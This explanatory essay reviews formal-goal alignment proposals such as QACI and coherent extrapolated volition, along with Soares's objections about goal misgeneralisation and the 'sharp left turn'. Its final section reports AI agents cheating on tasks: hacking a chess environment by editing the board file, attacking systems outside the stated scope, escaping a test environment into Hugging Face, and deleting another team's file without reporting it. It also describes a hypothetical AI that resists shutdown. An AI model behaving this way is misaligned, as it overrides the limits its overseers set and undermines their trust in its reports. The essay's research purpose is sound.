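# Objections to formal-goal approaches to AI alignment: can the goal be computed, and does it address the hard problems?

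## What a formal goal is and who has proposed one

Formal-goal alignment is a plan for making very capable AI systems safe by first writing a goal entirely in mathematics and then building an AI that pursues it. The goal would have to lead to good outcomes however capably the AI pursued it. The plan is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people would want them to pursue. Orthogonal, a small non-profit research group in Europe, set out the plan under this name in *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, published in May 2023. The group wanted a goal "fully made of math", with no human words for the AI to interpret. Most proposals for such goals come from agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are.

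A goal is usually expressed mathematically as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, a delivery robot's utility function might score an on-time parcel 10, a late one 6 and a broken one 0. The slow road always delivers late, so it is worth 6. The fast road has a 70 per cent chance of delivering on time and a 30 per cent chance of breaking the parcel, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, and a robot that maximises its average score will take it. If a broken parcel scored −10 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the fast road would be worth only 7 − 3 = 4 and the robot would take the slow one.

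A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough for a machine that has to take risks. In the discussion of June Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how her system, one of the proposals described below, would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that her functions would probably have to cover gambles as well as plain outcomes.

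Ordinary language supplies no such numbers. The instruction "make people happy", for example, leaves open whether happiness means pleasure now or contentment over a lifetime, whether it counts if a drug produces it, and whether people not yet born matter. If the programmers don't settle these questions, whatever notion of happiness the machine has picked up will settle them. Yudkowsky (2004) gave an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that is still in use. An AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

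An exact goal can still be a terrible one, though. Yudkowsky's companion example is an AI that is rewarded when pleased users press a button. Its goal amounts to "make this number bigger", which needs no interpreting, but the AI might go on to fill the solar system with storage for an ever-larger reward total.

### Alignment, computation and changing concepts

Alignment researchers divide the work into two parts. Outer alignment concerns whether the stated goal is one that people would want a machine to maximise, and inner alignment concerns whether the finished system actually pursues that goal. Human evolution is the standard example of an inner alignment failure, and Soares relies heavily on it in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and in apes hunger and sexual desire did this well. Humans later became clever enough to understand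 the connection, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Orthogonal's two steps match these two questions. The group first looks for a goal that would lead a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions. It then turns to designing a limited AI that does well enough. A goal could pass the first test even if no real machine could work it out, which is why two further terms matter.

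A quantity is computable if some program would eventually output it, and tractable if a program could do so with feasible time and memory. Trying every setting of 300 on-off switches is computable but intractable, because there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. Ku wrote her proposal as a computer program. In the discussion under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she said she knew of only one uncomputable part, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data), which a finite approximation could replace. She thought the rest should be computable, though the resources it needs "may be super-duper exponentially exponential".

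A goal about the real world also needs a way to specify which world the AI is in. Several proposals use the Solomonoff prior or a close variant. This prior treats every program that could have produced the observations as a candidate explanation and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 110-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the weight of a 100-bit one. Nobody can compute these weights exactly, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them.

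The last term is ontology shift, a change in the basic concepts with which an AI models the world. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a utility function that values heat, followed by the discovery that physics contains no basic substance called heat, only the disordered motion of particles. Arbital recommends valuing disordered kinetic energy from then on, which is an easy repair because the old concept maps neatly onto the new one. It recommends the same treatment for "people" and "free will", where the replacement is much less clear. Orthogonal wants a mathematical goal mainly because an AI's concepts "break and reshape" as it learns, and a goal stated in those concepts may break with them. Ku set the problem aside in her first version and took the world's ontology as given.

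### The proposals

The main proposals all rely on indirect normativity rather than trying to list what is good. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital argues for this approach with a thought experiment about the Ancient Greeks. If they had been able to instruct a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote personal virtue, including a glorious death in battle, and people today could easily make a similar mistake. Telling the machine to do what is "right" would not have helped the Greeks, because a machine needs "an actual computable question in there, not a word".

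The later proposals derive from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B had he known the facts. Extrapolating a volition extends this idea by asking what a person would want with more knowledge, more time to think and a character closer to the one they wish they had.

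The coherent version does this for all of humankind and acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the early AI was to leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

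The extrapolation may also have to go far beyond the present person. Yudkowsky asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky called the procedure that leads from the present Fred to the educated one "something complicated", and he defined coherent extrapolated volition in what he described as poetic terms. Strictly speaking, then, it is an English description of what a formal goal might contain.

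Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a precise version of the idea on 21 April 2012. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defined the goal, roughly, as whatever a person would settle on after reflecting at enormous length in idealised conditions. To his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously end in disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

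Ku's MetaEthical.AI followed in 2019. Her program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It works out each brain's beliefs and values, then what each person would value by their own standards for deciding what to value. It combines the results into a utility function for the AI.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022. It would have an AI identify the people who could have prevented its creation and serve their utility functions. Kosoy presented it as an outline that needed much more research. Soto (2022) raised several objections that November in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, and was sure Kosoy already knew of them.

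Tamsin Leake, who founded the group Orthogonal, proposed the Question-Answer Counterfactual Interval (QACI). It defines the goal by the answers a person would have given if a stored file had contained a different question. Leake named QACI as the group's foremost agenda in its announcement, *Orthogonal*. Leake and Persson then wrote the proposal out as mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. Orthogonal had at first used QACI to score whole worlds, but later changed it to score the AI's possible actions, hoping that a weaker system could then do something modest and useful, such as giving people readable advice.

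Few people work on formal-goal approaches. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put Kosoy's wider research programme at three full-time staff, and gave a rough figure of more than 500 for iterative alignment, which adjusts existing models by optimising their output.

### Goals for everything and specifications of one task

Each of these proposals would govern everything an AI does. For decades, computer scientists have written much narrower formal specifications, each covering a single task. A specification for a sorting program needs two conditions: the output contains exactly the items in the input, and no item is larger than the one after it. Both are purely mathematical, and a computer can check a proof that a given program meets them for every possible list. Neither condition covers memory use, but if the program wastes memory, its programmers can fix that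 later.

Omissions do far more harm in a goal that a machine maximises in everything it does than in a specification of one task. The machine will sacrifice anything the utility function leaves out as soon as doing so raises the score even slightly. An objection to formal goals for everything may therefore not apply to a specification of one task, and success in checking sorting programs is little evidence that anyone could write down human values.

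Some goals are hard to classify. Soares discusses a test, which he credits to Yudkowsky, where an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry is one bounded task, but "nothing else" covers every other action open to the AI. If an AI succeeded at that part, Soares would take it as a sign that the AI either is corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction, modification or shutdown, or understands very precisely what humans mean by inaction. He recommends giving humanity's first highly capable AI a simple, limited goal that ends the period of greatest danger. Extrapolating human values seems to him too difficult for a first task.

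### The two objections

One objection is that machines cannot compute these goals. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of the approach, lists common first reactions to QACI. Some people say it is not computable. Others ask how an AI could ever do all the simulating, which is an objection about tractability. Others say that anyone able to calculate such a thing with any precision could probably just upload some humans. They accept that the calculation is possible and ask why the goal would still be needed. The defence's reply is that a formal goal only has to point firmly at human values, and that a sufficiently capable AI will work out what those values are as it learns about the world.

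The other objection is that formal goals miss the hard problems of alignment, though critics don't all mean the same problems. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, Soares puts most of the difficulty in pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all", rather than in choosing the target. He also thinks it is hard to keep an AI aimed at its target, because he expects its abilities to carry over to new situations much better than the good behaviour its makers trained into it.

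Soares's test case, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), is building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He wrote that "we have basically no idea how to do this", even though diamond is about as easy to define as a goal could be (carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice). A reader of Orthogonal's 2023 essay similarly asked to see the approach work first on smaller problems such as corrigibility, diamond maximisation and symbol grounding (tying a symbol to the thing it stands for).

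For John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, the hard problem is reference. People care about things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether a friend is really happy, and a builder has to point the machine at those things rather than at a stand-in. In *The Pointers Problem* he called this "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". His worry applies to the formula itself, because a precise formula can still refer to the wrong thing. Soares's worry would remain even with a perfect formula, because someone would still have to build a machine that pursued it.

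Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2004, when he wrote that defining what a friendly AI should want was a life-or-death problem but not *the* life-or-death problem. The hard part, he wrote, was designing a framework for a stable goal that would not wipe out humanity by default. But he also thought a project that solved everything else could fail just as easily at the last step, choosing the goal, as at the first.

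## The case for formal goals

*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* starts from a world that has survived the arrival of superintelligent AI and asks what somebody must have built for that to happen. Leake calls this backchaining, and she thinks it saves researchers from spending years on questions such as what GPT-4 wants. She expects that somebody will sooner or later build a strong agent that pursues one coherent goal, and that by default nobody will have chosen that goal. "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI", she wrote. In her view, a safe agent would need both a good goal and a design with a place to put it.

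In her view, language models have no such place because the notion of a goal barely applies to them. She also argues that people only see weak systems of this sort because nobody survives to see strong ones. She thinks language models might still help with the design work, and she could imagine asking the large AI companies to merge and assist once a design existed.

### Why the goal should be mathematics

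The argument for a mathematical goal rests on ontology shift, which happens when an AI replaces its model of the world with a better one. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a neural network that matches "somebody is suffering", and they build the AI's goal around keeping that pattern inactive. After an ontology shift, the goal may refer to nothing, or to whatever now occupies the pattern's place. Leake thinks such methods fail during the kind of self-improvement that an AI able to save the world would pursue.

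Mathematics is much less vulnerable to this problem. Seventeen is prime whatever matter is made of. One reader of the essay objected that even the foundations of mathematics could drift, since philosophers still dispute them. This objection seems weak here, because people on different sides of those disputes rarely disagree about what a program prints if it runs and stops. The connection between the mathematics and the world is a more serious weakness. A formula about human values has to pick out some humans, and a description of where they are could break just as the concept of suffering did. Orthogonal's own proposal, QACI, is largely an attempt to build that connection from something that survives a change of physics.

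Leake also wants the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning safe from some level of capability upward, rather than only up to some level. Human raters, for instance, can keep an AI honest only while they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A formal goal fixes the right answer in advance, so a more capable AI should get closer to it, much as a better calculator gives more digits of the square root of two.

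The drawback is that a weak AI will guess badly at what the formula favours, so the builders must make sure the system is capable enough before they launch it. Leake explained QACI in a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*, and a reader objected there that the scheme would probably need a strongly superintelligent AI to work. The reader preferred a system whose capability people could raise just far enough to end the danger. People could then see how such a system fails while it is still weak. Orthogonal would learn much less from early failures, since it already expects weak systems to do badly.

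An agent with a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because a changed agent would pursue something else. Alignment researchers usually list this among the dangers. Leake's last argument is that it becomes an advantage once the goal is right. The agent will then protect the goal and pass it on to whatever it builds next, so she thinks nobody needs to worry that it will mysteriously turn bad later. An agent with a wrong goal would protect that goal in the same way.

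### Separating the goal from the solver

Orthogonal tests a goal on an imaginary oracle because an oracle makes no calculation errors. If the oracle would do something terrible when pursuing the goal, the goal must be at fault.

Leake turns this separation into a rule for discussion. Anyone who has two problems to solve should solve each as if the other were already solved, so that the two solutions will work together. In her dialogue, one character asks how a machine could compute a whole universe. Another, told that it would make reasonable guesses, asks what happens if the mathematics describes some alien world instead of this one. The scientist who speaks for Leake tells them to stop moving the goalposts. Whoever designs the solver has to work out how it can guess well, and whoever writes the goal has to make sure the formula describes the right world.

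Her example of guessing is the question of whether a certain boy in a certain room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Formally, the answer depends on the entire history of the universe up to that point, which nobody could compute, but anybody who knows the boy can answer. An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that its formula is "highly uncomputable". The hope is to approximate it with something like logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

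The rule is reasonable, but each half of the plan depends heavily on the other. Leake assumes a solver that tries to pick a high-scoring answer to a mathematical problem and has no other goal. She does not assume that it avoids harmful side effects, so the builders have to confine it tightly enough that its answer is its only useful influence on the world. She thinks building such a solver is still hard, though the problem is narrower and better defined than what people usually mean by inner alignment, a term she dislikes. Outsiders can't judge whether she is right, because Orthogonal considers work on the solver dangerous to publish and Leake asks people with ideas about it to get in touch privately.

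### How QACI finds a question and an answer

QACI (pronounced "quashy", according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*) starts with a person who generates a random file on a computer, perhaps several gigabytes long, and opens it straight away. The file contains gibberish, so the person carries on as usual. If it had contained a readable question, the person would have spent about a week on it and then saved an answer in another file. The rest of QACI is an attempt to define what that answer would have been, without using human words in the definition.

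The definition begins with every world that a program could generate, because the AI would have to interpret the words in a description like "on Earth, in 2023". Leake and Persson give more weight to worlds with simple beginnings, much as the Solomonoff prior does. Within each world, a moment's weight falls with the square of the number of computing steps before it, so step 1,000 gets about a millionth of the weight of step 1. If the weight halved at each step instead, the share of step 1,000 would begin with about 300 zeros after the decimal point, and a world as old as ours would count for almost nothing. They also imagine the worlds running on a quantum computer, because an ordinary one might need exponentially many steps to reproduce quantum physics.

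Physicists usually describe the world with continuous quantities, which no program handles exactly. Leake proposes running each world with one binary digit of precision, then starting again with two digits and running it for longer, and so on. Any finite stretch of history eventually gets enough digits that nobody living in it could notice the rounding. QACI still assumes that the world is some computation. When a character in the dialogue asks whether the mathematics could be repaired if this assumption proved wrong, the scientist replies that it would depend on how it was wrong, and that she can't answer.

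The next job is to find the file, which Leake calls a blob. Leake and Persson use pairs of programs. A splitting program f takes the complete state of a world, w, and separates it into the file b and everything else, which they write as τ (tau). A rebuilding program g puts a world back together:

f(w) = (b, τ) and g(b, τ) = w

If g receives a different file b′ of the same length, it returns g(b′, τ), the world as it would have been with b′ on the disk. As a toy example, suppose the whole world is the ten digits 0011101011, with the file in positions five to eight. Then b is 1010, and τ is the other six digits in their places. Replacing b with 0001 gives the world 0011000111.

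Countless pairs of programs fit these equations and most are useless. For example, f could carry a copy of the file inside itself and produce it whatever world it received. Leake and Persson therefore weight the pairs, roughly as follows:

weight(f, g) = simplicity(f, g) × average over b′ of [shared past of w and g(b′, τ) ÷ running time of f and g]

Longer programs count as less simple and get less weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. A copy of a one-gigabyte file takes eight billion bits, while directions to a particular disk in a particular computer should take far fewer, so the weighting favours programs that look for the file in the world over programs that contain a copy. The two programs are measured together, so information they both use, such as how this kind of disk stores data, counts only once. The shared-past term favours replacements that leave history unchanged, so a world in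 which only the file differs scores higher than one in which the twentieth century also went differently.

Two more files help tie the search to this world. The person makes one before the question file and the other after it, but before anyone launches the AI. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with a full explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. A hypothesis counts only if the question comes before the later file.

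Finally, the formula has to find the answer. A short answer such as "yes" appears in many places, so the person attaches a signature, a very long string that takes a lot of computation to produce. People must be able to do this computation, but the AI must not. One idea is to require a quantum computer and give the AI only ordinary ones. The formula then searches the future of the altered world for signed answers. For each way of reading them, it keeps those nearest in time, in the hope of finding what the person wrote and not something a later AI planted.

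Leake objects to the far simpler approach of letting the AI ask somebody what they want, arguing that an AI seeking a high score would manipulate the person, or tamper with the channel between them, until the answer made its job easy. In QACI, the week in question comes before anybody switches the AI on. The opening question is also a constant, so the AI can't choose wording that would manipulate whoever reads it. Leake took the idea of serving a past version of the user from Kosoy's PreDCA.

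### A chain of questions

Nobody could write a good guide to superintelligent action in a week, so QACI lets the person answer with a mathematical expression that may itself call QACI. Q(x) denotes the value of whatever the person would have written in reply to the question x.

Suppose the opening question, x₀, asks the person, Ana, to return a good scoring of actions. She spends the week listing ways such a scoring could go wrong, then answers with the expression Q(x₁), where x₁ contains her notes and a request to continue. Evaluating Q(x₁) means working out what Ana would have written if x₁ had been in the file from the start. In that case, she opens the file on the same Monday and remembers nothing of the other week, but she has the notes.

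She finds two problems in them and no longer trusts her own judgement. So she writes three versions of the task, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and an instruction to put the three replies into a further question, x₅, for comparison. In one of those weeks a truck hits her and the reply is blank. Ana at x₅ sees two usable replies and a blank, takes the better parts of both and writes out a complete scoring function, u. The whole chain then has the value

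Q(x₀) = Q(x₁) = Q(x₅) = u, where x₅ contains Q(x₂), Q(x₃) and Q(x₄)

Leake gives the truck as an example of an accident, and she proposes large branching structures with plenty of redundancy as the remedy. A chain could also be much longer. Ten thousand weeks in sequence would be about 190 years of work by someone who never ages. The notes must fit into the file, but a gigabyte of plain text can hold roughly a thousand long books.

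The person also has unlimited computing power, because the expression only has to have a value and nobody has to work it out. Ana could request the result of a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe and find it in the next week's file. Leake, when asked about the risk of running such computations, replied that the person just has to be careful. They could avoid very large computations, or wait until the researchers in the chain have proofs that the ones they run are safe.

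Leake regards QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky had called the process that turns the present person into a wiser one "something complicated", and QACI leaves the person to work out that process, one week at a time. But it starts from one person, or whoever that person decides to consult, rather than from all of humanity. Leake expects a reasonable person to use the power to let everyone keep reflecting on what they value, rather than to impose the tastes of 2023 on them forever.

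### The final score

Each chain ends in a function that gives every available action a number from 0 to 1. Different hypotheses about the world, or about where in it the files are, lead to different functions, and the formula combines them. In simplified notation:

Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) × Σᵤ p(u | h) × u(a)

Here a is an action, and h is a hypothesis with weight w(h). Each hypothesis specifies how a universe begins and runs, and where the question and the two supporting files are in it. The term p(u | h) is the share of the answers under h that amount to the scoring function u, and for each hypothesis these shares add up to 1. The AI's whole task is to find an action with as high a score as it can.

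Suppose, for illustration, that the correct hypothesis has weight 0.08 and a mistaken one 0.02, and that each leads to a single scoring function. Action A gets 0.9 under the correct hypothesis and 0.1 under the mistaken one, so its score is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.074. Action B gets 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is 0.064. The AI chooses A, so the mistaken hypothesis doesn't change the choice. Limiting scores to 1 helps, because otherwise a garbled answer could return a score of a trillion and determine the choice by itself. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* already guards against this.

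Making the shares add up to 1 matters too. Suppose the answer file is hard to find under the correct hypothesis, so that all the ways of finding it have a combined weight of 0.001, compared with 0.01 under the mistaken one. If the formula multiplied by these figures, the correct hypothesis would count for 0.00008 and the mistaken one for 0.0002, and action B would score higher. Leake and Persson rescale the weights to prevent this, because once they have located the question, they want its answer however hard it is to find. They also consider replacing the plain average with a bargaining rule designed to make threats between scoring functions less effective.

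### Why the formula scores actions

Ana could instead return a utility function over whole worlds. Orthogonal moved away from scoring worlds partly because it hoped weaker systems could then do modest things. Leake and Persson add that a utility function would restrict the AI without making its guesses any easier. Ana loses nothing by scoring actions, since she can still score highly whatever she expects to lead to a good world. If she distrusts maximising anything over worlds, she can favour actions that build a cautious assistant which asks people what they want.

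Leake's other reason is that the AI has no cause to interfere with how its actions are scored. An AI that wants pleased users to press a button can seize the button, but in QACI the score of every action is a mathematical fact that nothing in the world can alter. Leake says the AI doesn't need to know that the mathematics describes the world it is in. She insists on the box because an AI free to act on that world would take it over, killing everyone, to get more computing power and find a better answer.

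The simplest version of the AI gives one answer and halts. The answer might be a command that the builders then run on a Linux computer. Leake expects that the command will almost certainly build and launch a second, better AI, designed to act in the world over time and to keep its goal while improving itself. This is hard to reconcile with the hope for a weak system that offers readable advice. A command that prints a page of suggestions and a command that launches a superintelligence both count as one action, and the formula selects whichever scores higher.

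### Data and diamonds

When a reader asked to see Soares's test case, an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, Orthogonal answered that maximising diamond is harder than alignment and that aiming at it is a mistake. Diamond is defined in terms of present physics, as carbon atoms in a tetrahedral lattice, so an AI that discovers a deeper theory has to work out again what counts as diamond. A file avoids this problem because it is a pattern of information. Particles, fields or cells on a grid can all store the pattern, provided that some fairly short program can read it out.

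QACI therefore uses the file to reach a person and leaves the harder concepts to them. The group says that if the people in the chain wanted diamonds, QACI would solve diamond maximisation in the process. The group accepts that this gives those people power over the outcome, as it intended.

Leake makes a similar comparison with PreDCA, which searches the world for programs that behave like agents and then tries to make sure that it has found the user and not a nearby fly or the process of evolution. She prefers to search for something less abstract, with guarantees from information theory. The guarantee is strong for the random file, since a gigabyte of random bits is very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. But it doesn't cover the step from the question to the answer. That step needs a rebuilt world in which a person reads, thinks and types as they really would have, and the file's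 uniqueness can't ensure this. The reply to Soares also doesn't address his main complaint, that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue diamonds or anything else its builders choose.

### What Orthogonal expected, and where it stands

Leake's 2023 essay responds to the objection that Orthogonal's new kind of AI would not be ready in time with "yes, we still mostly die." She thought the plan would save fewer than half of possible futures, and maybe fewer than 10 per cent, but claimed it would account for most of the futures that anybody saved. In Orthogonal's founding announcement, she expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within months to years.

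Leake described the public mathematics as unfinished. She wrote that she had no education in mathematics and was doing the work because barely anyone else would. She had little confidence in some components, including the rule for weighting future moments. Her open problems included turning the one-answer AI into one that runs continuously and finding better ways to box it. She also wanted to stop anyone in one of the imagined weeks from launching a hostile superintelligence before the person had answered.

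In 2026 Orthogonal still existed but showed little public sign of progress on QACI. In March Leake still described herself as its co-founder and head of research. Its donation page carried the founding text almost unchanged, with the same forecast of months to years. Leake posts on the forum LessWrong as carado, and a copy of her list of posts saved in April showed only three newer than the 2023 formalisation. None of them was a new version of it. The latest, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, deals with a danger in the weighting over worlds, which is that hostile agents inside some of the simulated worlds might influence the result. Leake had also mentioned a simpler second version of QACI, which would drop the random file and identify the person as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer, but the list had no post on it. Orthogonal's policy is to keep solver research private,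 so it may have done more than it has published.

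## The case that the hard part is making an AI pursue any chosen goal

Even a complete and correct QACI formula would not address Soares's main worry, which is that getting a highly capable AI to pursue a chosen goal is harder than choosing the goal. This view regularly surprised people, who expected him to find the moral questions harder than the technical ones.

He doesn't object to the general idea behind QACI. He thinks any attempt to write out the nature of goodness by hand will fail, but that people can instead specify a process for finding out what humans value, as indirect normativity does. He disagrees about which problem to solve first, because a perfect formula is useless to builders who can't make a machine follow it.

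### The diamond maximiser

Soares's test case, the diamond-making AI, leaves out most of what people find difficult about alignment. The goal involves no human values, and the AI doesn't have to accept correction, since a diamond maximiser that fights off its makers still passes the test. Diamond is also far easier to define than telling the truth, which depends on the listener's state of mind and on which omissions count as honest.

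Soares expects that developers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but that it would do something else once it became far more capable. He would consider a working diamond maximiser an enormous advance, even though running one would be disastrous, because its builders would have learned how to keep a highly capable system directed at a goal they chose.

When Soares discusses a plan to train AIs to be truthful, he asks how the developers would get truthfulness into the system and how they would keep it there. Both questions apply to a formal goal. Orthogonal has an answer to the second, since a mathematical goal keeps its meaning when the AI's concepts change, and an agent that has a goal will protect it. But its published work mostly assumes the AI already has the goal.

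### How training leaves the goal open

Developers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a score, run the network on many examples and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers in whichever direction raises the score. The score is mathematical, with no words left to interpret, so in a narrow sense every trained network already has a formal goal. But the network may not pursue it. Training scores only what a network does on the training examples, so two networks that behave alike on those examples get the same score even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

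Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent to run and jump through obstacle courses, rewarding it only for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the course.

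Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and compare an agent that seeks coins with one that just runs right. Both average 10 in training, so the score doesn't favour either. Now suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of the courses, and the agent that runs right misses half of those coins. Its average drops to 10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9, so the score now slightly favours the agent that seeks coins. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in even 2 per cent of the courses made the failure much less common. But they knew which two goals the training had confused, and nobody has a list of the possible goals for a system that might end up pursuing almost anything.

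Shah and colleagues collected more cases in another 2022 paper, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained with a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points. In another case, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of asking for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?"

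These systems were weak by today's standards, and their mistakes were harmless. But the CoinRun result bears directly on formal goals, because the reward was exact and correct and the agent still learned to do something else.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expects this gap to become much more dangerous. He thinks an AI will at some point start to work well far outside its training, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It won't need practice at each task, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls this change the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI won't keep behaving well after it.

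He illustrates the prediction with an invented company, OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in many games and simulations to pursue an objective that they describe in English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to stop strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. It had been trained not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training carries over well because accurate beliefs help with any task. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, because an AI with almost any goal does better if it keeps running.

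Soares argues that the same habits of accurate and useful thinking help with very different tasks. Someone who adds badly will keep getting results that expose the error, whether they are counting apples or money, but nothing comparable exposes a wrong goal. An AI whose goal is diamonds and an AI whose goal is human flourishing both benefit from correct physics, so becoming more capable doesn't push either towards the other's goal. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter".

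He thinks this would happen even with a perfect objective. In Soares's summary of a conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, Hebbar suggests that anyone with the "one true objective function" could simply train hard until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and he expects AIs to gain abilities in a similar way, with nothing correcting their goals as they do. If he is right, training an AI on the QACI formula would fail even if developers could calculate the right score for every action.

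The comparison with evolution has an obvious gap, because developers can look for bad goals and change the training, whereas natural selection had no foresight of inventions like condoms. Soares agrees that this gives developers a better chance, but he thinks the clever ideas he has considered would fail, and he mostly defers the detailed reasons. He is also vague about how the new abilities would arise. An AI might reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after its release, and these would cause different problems for preserving its goal. Without a worked-out example, it is hard to tell whether existing methods would fail.

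The argument is also hard to test in advance. Soares wrote that he would not be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions, because he already expected that. He could imagine changing his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted his picture, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of capability without any such break. He hoped to recognise those thresholds when he saw them. He thought most of the advance evidence had already arrived, so he admitted that people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late.

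### Cheating by recent AI agents

Researchers have since measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. In 2025 Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88 per cent of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

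In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied tasks with explicit limits. Models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters while staying within a stated scope. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat, including by searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the scope. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

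AISI had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

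In the same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios involve ordinary work in 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's tracker with others in InternetUA's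 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
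| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

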